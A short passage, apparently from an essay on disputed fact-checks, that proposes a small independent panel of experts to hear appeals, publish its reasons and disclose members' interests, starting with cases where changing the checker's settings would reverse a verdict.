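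A small independent panel could hear more of these cases, including complaints by readers. In the barrier case, a statistician and a hydrologist could decide whether the insurer's comparison should appear beside the claim. Somebody has to appoint the panel, and its members can also be biased, so it should publish its reasons and its members' interests and let others challenge appointments. To keep appeals manageable, it could start with disputes where a reasonable change to the checker's settings would reverse the verdict.
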